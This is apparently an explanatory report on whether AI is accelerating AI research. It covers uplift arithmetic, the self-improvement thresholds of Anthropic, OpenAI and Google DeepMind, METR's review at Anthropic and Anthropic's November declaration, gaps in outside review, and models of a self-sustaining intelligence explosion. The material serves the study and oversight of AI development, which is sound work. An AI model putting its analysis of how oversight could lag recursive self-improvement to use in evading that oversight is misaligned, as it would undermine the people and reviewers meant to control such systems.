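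AI's share of the progress is also different from its share of the speed-up. Suppose the same laboratory used to make 1.0 units of progress a month and now makes 2.0, and that its staff, who have grown in number, could now make 1.2 without AI. AI then accounts for 0.8 of the 1.0-unit increase, or 80 percent of the speed-up, but only 40 percent of the progress. METR's tentative figure of about 80 percent for Anthropic is a share of the speed-up, and a reader could easily mistake it for a share of the progress.

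### Working back from the pace to the researchers

Another approach is to estimate how much faster researchers would have to work for AI to have caused a given acceleration. For a doubling of the pace, Cotra assumed that AI contributed entirely by improving algorithms, while training compute kept growing as before. She estimated that algorithms would then have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widened this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain, then squared it to get a labour uplift of 4 to 9 at first, and perhaps 10 by now.

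If algorithms supplied a share *s* of the old growth, they have to improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast to double total growth. A share of one half gives a multiple of 3, and a share of two thirds gives 2.5. Cunningham and colleagues' growth rates imply roughly the same range. If training compute grew 3.3-fold a year, like the stock of AI chips, and algorithmic efficiency grew 3.5- to tenfold, algorithms supplied between 51 and 66 percent of the growth, which gives multiples of about 3.0 to 2.5. On their simplest measure, algorithmic efficiency grew only 2.5-fold, and the multiple would be 3.3.

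Cotra squares the result because she gives labour and experiments equal weight. The table shows how the answer changes with the weight given to labour and the size of the speed-up that AI caused, assuming that half of the old growth came from algorithms.

| Overall pace with AI's help | Algorithmic progress | Uplift if labour has two thirds of the weight | Uplift if labour has half | Uplift if labour has one third |
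|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 1.5 times | 2 times | 2.8 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 5.2 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 times | 5 times | 11 | 25 | 125 |

METR would not be surprised if the overall pace at Anthropic were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, so even with equal weights the uplift could be anywhere from 2.6 to 25.

The formula may be wrong. It implies that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If labour and experiments are instead poor substitutes, an uplift of *L* might make algorithms improve 2*L* / (*L* + 1) times as fast. An uplift of 10 would then give a factor of 1.8, an uplift of 100 would give 1.98, and the factor would never reach 2. Under that formula, AI could not have tripled the rate of algorithmic progress just by speeding up people's work.

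There is some evidence that testing holds researchers back, although it comes from science in general. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and spending most of that time on more research. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to check AI's output. In an AI laboratory, the equivalent would be a longer queue of experiments waiting for chips. That would suggest giving labour less weight, which would raise the uplift needed for a given speed-up.

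AI can also help with experiments directly, which Cotra's simple version leaves out. If AI rewrites the code so that each experiment needs half the compute, the laboratory can run twice as many. Tripling algorithmic progress then requires an uplift of 4.5 instead of 9. But the agents also need chips. If they use a fifth of the chips that would have run experiments, the required uplift rises from 9 to about 11.

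The final increase to 10 is the most sensitive part of the calculation. Cotra reasons that growth in staff and compute used to be just enough to offset ideas becoming harder to find. To keep algorithms improving at a higher rate, labour has to grow faster than before, and because hiring continues at about the old rate, AI's uplift has to make up the difference.

The square-root formula gives a rough estimate of this effect. If staff doubles and experiment compute triples every year, the uplift has to grow sixfold a year for algorithms to improve twice as fast as before, from 4 at the start to about 10 after six months and 24 after a year. For algorithms to improve three times as fast, it has to grow 36-fold a year, from 9 to 54 after six months and 324 after a year. An uplift of 324 is hard to believe, so if progress at Anthropic did double for a full year, AI probably did not cause all of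 it from the start. Bot Mutiny relays a similar view from METR, that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Ideas may also be getting harder to find more slowly than the calculation assumes.

Cotra finds it reassuring that her figure of 10 is close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about 12. The match is only modest support, because her method could have produced anything from 4 to well over 20, and self-reports have been wrong before. If the staff overestimated by the same factor of 1.5 as the developers in METR's first trial, their real uplift would be about 8.

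Running the calculation forwards gives a more demanding test. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift from coding agents was about 2.5. With equal weights throughout, this makes algorithms improve 1.6 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 times as fast. That is close to the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that, according to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who helped Cotra with her modelling, had expected for this year. For the pace to have doubled, the uplift must have grown a great deal since the second quarter of 2026, or AI must help much more with the rest of the job than with code, or something besides AI must be involved. Cotra's calculation can't show which of these is true, because it assumes that AI caused the speed-up.

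### Evidence that would separate the causes

The most direct evidence would come from comparing teams that use AI with teams that work without it. A company could assign teams to the two groups at random, give each team the same chips, and measure how much each team reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed score. If the progress of similar teams varies by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, nine teams in each group would probably be enough to detect a doubling in speed. Detecting a 20 percent speed-up would take nearly 120 in each group.

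Even then, the teams without AI would benefit from it by using tools it had improved and hearing about ideas their colleagues had found with it. Some of their members might not have written code by hand for months, which would make AI look more helpful than it was. A company could reduce this last problem by giving the comparison teams last year's model instead of no model. It could also give each new internal model to a randomly chosen half of the teams a month early. Both designs would disrupt work much less than taking AI away, but they measure only the benefit of the newer model, and a one-month head start is too short to show whether the extra experiments led to anything.

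A company could also trace individual advances to their source by recording, for each change that went into a new model, who proposed it, who designed and ran the tests, and how much compute it saved. Suppose three changes cut the training compute needed by factors of 2, 2 and 1.5, or sixfold in total, and AI proposed only the last one. AI's proposals account for about 23 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The records should include failed ideas too, because an AI that proposes 1,000 changes to find one good one may have used a lot of the laboratory's compute.

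Tracing can show whether AI supplies ideas or mainly carries out other people's, but not what would have happened without AI. If a researcher would have thought of the third change two months later, AI brought it forward by only two months. It is also still hard to divide the credit when AI suggests ten directions and a researcher chooses one. Reviewers who do not know where an idea came from could at least estimate how soon people would have found it without AI.

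Holding compute fixed would separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more chips. A company could train one small model with last year's methods and another with this year's, using the same amount of compute for each, and measure how much better the second is. If it repeated this every quarter and also kept the budget for experiments fixed, a rise in the rate of improvement could not be due to more chips. The rise could still come from new staff or from one good method, so the company would have to combine this test with one of the other designs. Some methods also help large models much more than small ones, and repeating the comparison at full scale would be very expensive.

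Existing records can narrow down the causes of a speed-up. If AI is responsible, progress should speed up after staff receive a better internal model, especially in the research where they use it most. If chips are responsible, progress should speed up after new data centres open. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data it saw at Anthropic, which includes training compute in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models and analyses of the speed-up from AI. Such data could support this comparison, but METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, even for researchers who had seen it.

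## How companies set such thresholds, and how Anthropic's came to be declared met

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have a written policy on the most serious risks from their models that includes a threshold for AI that speeds up or takes over AI research. The companies set these thresholds to decide when they need stronger safeguards, not to date the arrival of AGI. But a company can use internal records that outsiders never see to judge whether it has met its threshold, and Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its own.

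### Three policies

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it can do AI research without people. As evidence of this, OpenAI accepts either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, made in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace the company can sustain for several months.

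OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on complying with new laws in California and the European Union, and wrote that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level if Google has used it to develop AI and progress has become substantially faster than the historical rate, though Google gives no number for "substantially". A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.

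Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets one threshold that the company can meet in two ways. It meets the ability test if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. It meets the pace test if it can "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the earlier rate, but automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

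| Threshold | What it measures | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Ability, judged by how much it helps staff | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Ability, or a pace five times as fast | Human scientists, or progress in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Pace | Historical rates of progress |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Ability | Any Google team that improves AI |
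| Anthropic, ability test | Ability | Its whole research staff |
| Anthropic, pace test | Pace, twice as fast | The faster of two rates without much help from AI |

A laboratory whose pace AI had doubled would probably reach Google's acceleration level and could meet Anthropic's threshold, but it would fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. If half of the old growth came from algorithms, they would have to improve nine times as fast to make overall progress five times as fast. If labour and experiments also have equal weight, AI would have to make the researchers 81 times as productive. OpenAI's Critical level is therefore much closer to an intelligence explosion than Anthropic's threshold is.

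### How Anthropic's wording changed

In March 2025 Anthropic divided its threshold for AI research into two levels. The lower level was AI that could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher was AI that could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", roughly the growth of effective compute. In February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but wrote that crossing it was getting harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

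Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new wording described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace at which models improve or the productivity of researchers. On 2 April Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace. With the equal weights used above, doubling productivity would raise the overall pace by only about 20 percent.

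The July wording does not mention calendar years. Anthropic now compares its pace with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. In its example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so twice the pace would be 81-fold growth a year.

The choice of baseline makes a large difference. If the pace before the 2024 speed-up on Epoch AI's index was typical of 2018 to 2024, the field had almost doubled that pace before AI was doing much of the work, and Anthropic would have had only the cause of the speed-up left to argue about. The July baseline is harder to beat because it includes the faster progress that came with reasoning models.

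The July policy also has no equivalent of the old entry-level threshold. A model that could do a new recruit's work might still be far from replacing the entire research staff, so the threshold is now much higher on ability alone. Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards, which would partly restore the one it removed.

### The February report and the staff survey

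The new policy also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic has to publish every three to six months. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

METR reviewed the argument and did not think the report supported its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's size and wording and found that it offered too few possible answers. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative, which can matter in a small survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that much of the other evidence was not public, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

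METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because it had evaluated the model itself and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. The weak survey did little harm in February because the model was not close to full automation, but a survey like that would have been a poor way to settle the closer case that came in the summer.

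### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Up to Claude Opus 4.6, the scores of its best models had risen by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, scored about 5.8 points above that trend, or roughly five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored in line with the earlier trend, but it was less capable than Mythos Preview, so its score did not show how fast the frontier was advancing.

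Anthropic was confident that the gains it could identify came from people, not AI. In interviews, the researchers involved confirmed that they had made them without significant help from the models of the time. Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were sensitive. It estimated that AI's overall effect fell well short of doubling the pace of its research.

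These interviews can establish who had an idea, but they are worse at showing how much time AI saved those people on their other work. Kwa's figures allow a rough check. In his simplest model, the 2.5-fold rise in code per person by the end of 2025 implies a labour uplift of about 1.6, which would make overall progress about 13 percent faster. Even a full year at that pace would have put Anthropic only a month and a half ahead, so I think the company was probably right that most of the jump had another cause.

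This does not settle why progress stayed fast afterwards, since a single human discovery would explain only one jump.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, published mid-month, assessed the company's models as of 15 July and rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the document, found noticeably less conviction behind this rating, partly because models were already close to the maximum score on the company's best task-based tests.

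Anthropic also wrote in the report that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of progress "by less than a factor of 2", according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025, but believed that its models had been a key factor in keeping progress fast since then.

The private version gave a different impression. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which saw both versions, calculated that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

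Both 1.97 and 1.2 are less than two, but a reader would draw very different conclusions from them. An acceleration of 1.97 fits 23.6 months of progress at the earlier rate into a year, while the threshold requires 24. No benchmark can measure capability precisely enough to detect a difference of less than two weeks. Anthropic's wording was accurate, but the public still could not know how close the company was to its own threshold.

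In its review of the August report, METR considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. But Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published that review on 5 November, together with its much larger assessment of acceleration at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews, examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, and saw forecasts of how a future model would score. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

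Lorica notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR could question Anthropic's analysis and redo parts of it, but it probably had to take many of the underlying scores on trust.

| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth in AECI since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast |
| 95 percent confidence interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 |
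| Range across alternative ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same comparison with all developers' models included | 1.4 times as fast |
| Overall judgement of the pace on well-specified tasks | About twice as fast, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Share of the current acceleration that is due to AI | A majority, perhaps 80 percent |

METR considered evidence that it could not publish as well as the index result, so the overall judgement is not simply that result rounded up. Brinsa reports that most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the assessment supported the figure of two. They were more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

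Under an agreed procedure, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, since explaining how a laboratory got faster might help its competitors do the same. But the redactions leave outsiders with little evidence except the index, and the result it gives depends heavily on the choice of analysis.

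On 6 November Cotra compared the public findings with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had not taken part in the assessment or seen the unredacted version. Her reading is reasonable if the baseline is the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. METR's central judgement was that the last year contained about two years of progress at the earlier pace, which is how Anthropic defines a doubling.

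The result can differ under the policy's other baseline, the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI makes Anthropic only about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If AI continued to account for 80 percent of the increase, the overall pace would have to reach 2.7 times the old pace to be double the pace without AI.

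| Overall pace, compared with the old one | Pace without AI | Overall pace divided by pace without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 2.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

It is unclear whether Anthropic means this. "The rate we'd expect" could refer to an estimate of today's pace without AI, as in the table, or to a forecast that someone would have made before AI began to help. Anthropic passes at about 2.0 if the phrase means the forecast, but falls short if it means the estimate. The fastest observed rate is also open to dispute, because the policy's footnote requires three model generations without defining a generation.

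METR's baseline period could instead lead it to understate the acceleration. The period runs to October 2025, eight months after Anthropic released the preview of Claude Code, so AI may already have been helping a little. If AI had raised the baseline pace by 5 percent, a measured doubling would be a 2.1-fold acceleration over the pace without AI. This correction is small, but it is larger than the 0.03 at issue in the August dispute.

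### Two weeks of amendments

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. To do this in the United States, a company must file a registration statement, called an S-1, which describes its business and the risks to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October. Zinner compared it with the two amendments that followed.

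In the original filing, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its policy. It also said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. In the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, the company wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The model did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers.

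The next day, Anthropic amended the S-1 again, removing the sentence about not having designated any model and declaring the threshold met. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

The system card and the filing need not contradict each other. The card assesses one model, while the filing describes where the company expects its research to go. Under the policy, an expectation alone can be enough to meet the threshold. Investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of such a filing, so Anthropic had a reason to disclose its decision there promptly.

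### Observed or expected

A good argument for counting expected progress is that a benchmark score arrives only after researchers have found a new method, trained a model with it and tested the result. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". If it waited for two or three more models to confirm a doubling, it would add safeguards months after the research that made them necessary.

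Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's expectation because the company has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, or how much acceleration it expects from them and when. METR saw forecasts for a future model but could not publish them.

The policy also sets no limit on how far ahead a company may look when it uses the word "expect". Suppose a laboratory is working at 1.4 times its old pace and expects the pace to rise by 20 percent a year. It would pass twice its old pace in about two years, so it could declare the threshold met now or wait until then, and claim either way to have followed the policy's wording. This objection applies less to Anthropic's position in November, because METR's central estimate of its observed progress was already close to a factor of two.

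A company could act early and still let someone check its judgement by giving an outside reviewer a dated forecast of its index scores for the next 12 months and stating how confident it would need to be to declare the threshold met. The forecast could stay confidential until the scores were known. The reviewer could then report whether the company had been right, and whether it had expected a doubling long before it announced one.

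Given the same events, the other two companies' pace thresholds would be met later. Google's acceleration level refers to progress that has already sped up, and in October the company reported no significant acceleration of its research as a whole. OpenAI requires several months of sustained speed. Anthropic could therefore declare its threshold met first even if all three companies had accelerated equally.

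Anthropic announced its decision on 10 November. By METR's measurements, the pace had changed about a year earlier.

### What the declaration requires of Anthropic

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. In the policy, the company plans to do ambitious security research, keep records of all critical AI development and have an AI search them for threats, and systematically check how its models behave. It also aims to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, meeting the threshold commits the company to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

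Anthropic had begun or completed some of this work before the declaration. It launched the security research projects by early April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it also finished the work on testing its own safeguards on 6 October, almost three months early. For this work, it compared an automated system with the results of its bug bounties, which reward people for finding ways past its filters on biological weapons.

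Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. At this threshold, a developer should be able to make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers could not steal its models and use them to cause a catastrophe, and that its own employees, including the chief executive, could not misuse them in that way. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following these recommendations alone, because a rival that ignored them would move ahead. But it says that if it clearly had the lead, it would delay development until it could make such a case.

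If meeting the threshold stopped all development, everyone at the company would have a strong reason to find that the pace fell just short of it. The modest consequences weaken that incentive, but they also mean that the declaration changes rather little. On 2 December Anthropic updated its policy page, which still listed the July version as the latest.

### Who gets to judge

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how the company responds. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees choose some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report only if the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers pose similar risks anyway.

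The rules on outside review are partly circular. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic wrongly concluded that a model was below the threshold, it would not have to get the review most likely to correct the mistake. The trust can also ask for a review, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that it had not done so for the August report. METR reviewed the section on automated research only because Anthropic had separately given it access.

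The November declaration makes this rule harder to apply. Anthropic says it has met the threshold but has not named a model that crosses it, so one could argue that none of its models is "highly capable" yet. That reading would be strange, because external review of Risk Reports is also one of the measures Anthropic plans for this threshold. The next report is due by mid-February 2027, so the question will come up soon.

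When an external review takes place, the rules are fairly strong. The reviewer cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and sees the whole report except what Anthropic must legally withhold. It then publishes its disagreements and comments on the redactions. But Anthropic chooses the reviewer, with the trust's approval, and does not have to change its decision.

OpenAI also relies on its own staff. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, oversees the Preparedness Framework and recommends safeguards. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but the model's system card listed no outside evaluator for self-improvement. The critique calls for independent bodies to decide when a company has crossed the threshold, and for a clearer definition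 of a superhuman research scientist.

Anthropic's case supports the demand for outside evaluation. Without METR, the public would have known only that the acceleration in July was below a factor of two. But an evaluator that a company invites in can lose its access. Mowshowitz favours the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then see the unredacted assessment even if the company objected, though they would still need specialists to interpret evidence on which METR's own staff disagreed.

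## Testing whether the improvement sustains itself

Under Anthropic's pace test, a doubling counts only if the trend also seems likely to bring further acceleration. Neither a doubled pace nor the full automation of AI research would show that further acceleration will follow.

### Why fully automated research can slow down

In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine a lab with a fixed number of chips and a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

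| Doubling | Papers, if the number triples each time | Time | Papers, if the number grows by half each time | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| 3 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |
| 4 | 54 | 6.8 months | 6.8 | 0.8 months |

If the number of papers triples with each doubling, progress slows down even though no person does any of the work, because the workload grows faster than the workforce. If the number grows by only half, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit within eight months. Real software would reach physical limits before then, but it might improve enormously first.

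Acceleration could also sustain itself without full automation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats research as a set of tasks, some of which still need people. In his model AI never takes over the last of these tasks, but if people's share of the work shrinks fast enough, the tasks left to them stop holding back the rest. Using METR's data on task lengths, he estimates that each doubling of AI's time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. If people did 10 percent of a laboratory's work, their share would fall to 4 percent after one doubling and 1.6 percent after two.

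### The two feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues first model a laboratory without AI assistance. Its monthly progress on algorithms depends on how many researchers it has and how good the algorithms already are. Better algorithms can make the next improvement easier, by giving researchers better tools, or harder, because the easy ideas have already been used.

An elasticity measures the size of such an effect as the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 percent change in one input. If making the algorithms 1 percent more efficient raises the monthly improvement by 0.3 percent, the elasticity is 0.3. Steady growth requires an elasticity of 1, because the monthly improvement has to increase in proportion to efficiency. If efficiency is 100 and rises by 10 a month, it grows 10 percent a month, but once it reaches 200 it has to rise by 20 a month to grow as fast. With an elasticity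 below 1, growth slows unless the laboratory keeps hiring. Studies of industries from farming to semiconductors have found elasticities well below 1.

The next step is to add AI. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of its two elasticities. If 1 percent more efficiency raises capability by 0.5 percent, and 1 percent more capability raises the monthly improvement by 1.2 percent, the loop contributes 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. With the direct effect of 0.3, the total is 0.9, and growth still slows. If AI becomes more useful in research, so that 1 percent more capability adds 1.6 percent, the loop contributes 0.8 and the total is 1.1. Growth then speeds up with the same staff and the same chips. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

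direct effect of algorithms + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

Nothing in this condition refers to a level of intelligence, or to whether people still work at the laboratory.

### Three quantities and a first calibration

To connect the condition to data, Cunningham and colleagues combine staff, AI researchers and experiments into a single quantity, research effort. The condition then becomes

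return to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from algorithms > 1

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.
- The research gain from capability is the percentage rise in research effort that comes from a 1 percent rise in AI capability.
- The capability gain from algorithms is the percentage rise in capability that comes from a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency.

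They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. They estimate the capability gain from algorithms at about 6.5, based on the relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point must raise research effort by about 15 percent (1 divided by 6.5).

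Hardly any evidence exists on how much each added point of AI capability raises research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated their uplift from AI at about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, which makes the product about 0.6. For the product to reach 1, the gain would have to be about 15 percent a point, enough to multiply research effort more than ninefold over the same 16 points. They conclude that AI progress had not become self-sustaining over this period.

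The 9 percent is probably too high as an average. The staff may have overestimated their uplift. Even if it was truly fourfold, it would only double research effort when labour and experiments are weighted equally, which is about 4 percent per point.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points added 5 percent each, the last eight must have added 13 percent each to reach a factor of four. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably increasing, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

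The 15 percent threshold is no more certain. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, based on a 2024 study of the first large training run. If efficiency across the whole process of building a model grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate they cite, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which the same 9 percent would exceed. But research effort may also be growing faster than the threefold a year they assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew fivefold a year, the threshold would rise to about 23 percent.

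I would therefore treat the result as a method with provisional numbers. The paper is also dated 15 September, seven weeks before METR published its findings on Anthropic.

### Does research pay for itself once AI does all of it?

Eth and Davidson consider a simpler case, in which AI already does all the research. Doubling the quality of the software then doubles the research effort, so whether progress accelerates depends only on the return to research, *r*. This is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In their hypothetical laboratory, *r* is about 0.6 if the total number of papers triples while software quality doubles, and about 1.7 if the total grows by half.

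People have been improving algorithms for decades, so researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over that work. Eth and Davidson compare how fast efficiency and the research workforce grew in a field. For algorithms in general, for example, they estimate that efficiency grew 28 percent a year and the workforce about 7 percent, which gives an *r* of 4. They treat that figure with particular caution, because the number of people with programming jobs or computing degrees is a crude measure of research.

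Their overall best guess was 1 to 4. They lowered it to 0.5 to 2 for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had more computation for experiments every year. Tadepalli compares his estimate with those of three other teams: Davidson and Thomas Houlden, Ege Erdil and colleagues, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Evidence | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
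| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Language models, mainly the compute needed to run them (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes a slowdown. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a paper for policymakers, describes the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed but treats radical acceleration as a real possibility. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that that paper's central estimates imply an *r* of about 1.39.

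Whether *r* is above or below 1 would matter a great deal within a year. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days if *r* is 0.7, but 19, 12, 8 and 5 days if *r* is 3. Even if *r* is 0.7, software would become about 30 times as good in less than a year, so a burst of rapid progress after automation would not show that *r* was above 1.

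Tadepalli argues that a single *r* is incomplete because it implies that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. In his model, acceleration sustains itself only if AI learns new kinds of research task and becomes cheaper to run, both quickly enough. If it only learns new tasks, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more work, and if it only becomes cheaper, the tasks that people still do limit the pace of research.

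He estimates a return of 3.45 for new tasks, well above the required 1, but only 1.07 for cheaper running, the figure in the table. When he varied his assumptions across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations. He warns that the 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence. The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure. Acceleration never sustained itself in the fifth of simulations where running costs fell slowest, but it did in 85 percent of the fifth where costs fell fastest.

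### The recursive reproduction number

An epidemic grows when each infected person infects more than one other. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

reproduction number = (research gain × share of the gain that gets through) / rate at which research gets harder

Improvements amplify one another when the reproduction number is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. Suppose a small improvement in AI could make later research 1.5 percent more productive, but only 60 percent of that gain gets through review, testing and training into the next model. The real gain is then 0.9 percent. If the same improvement also makes further progress 0.8 percent harder, the reproduction number is 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1. If only 50 percent of the original gain gets through, the number is about 0.9. A company could therefore cross the threshold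 by clearing a backlog of human reviews, without any change in its AI.

When progress is measured by algorithmic efficiency, this condition is mathematically the same as that of Cunningham and colleagues. Burtsev mainly adds the delay before an improvement is built into a better research tool. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a new model every six months, a gain can grow at most 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25-fold in a year, however many chips the company has.

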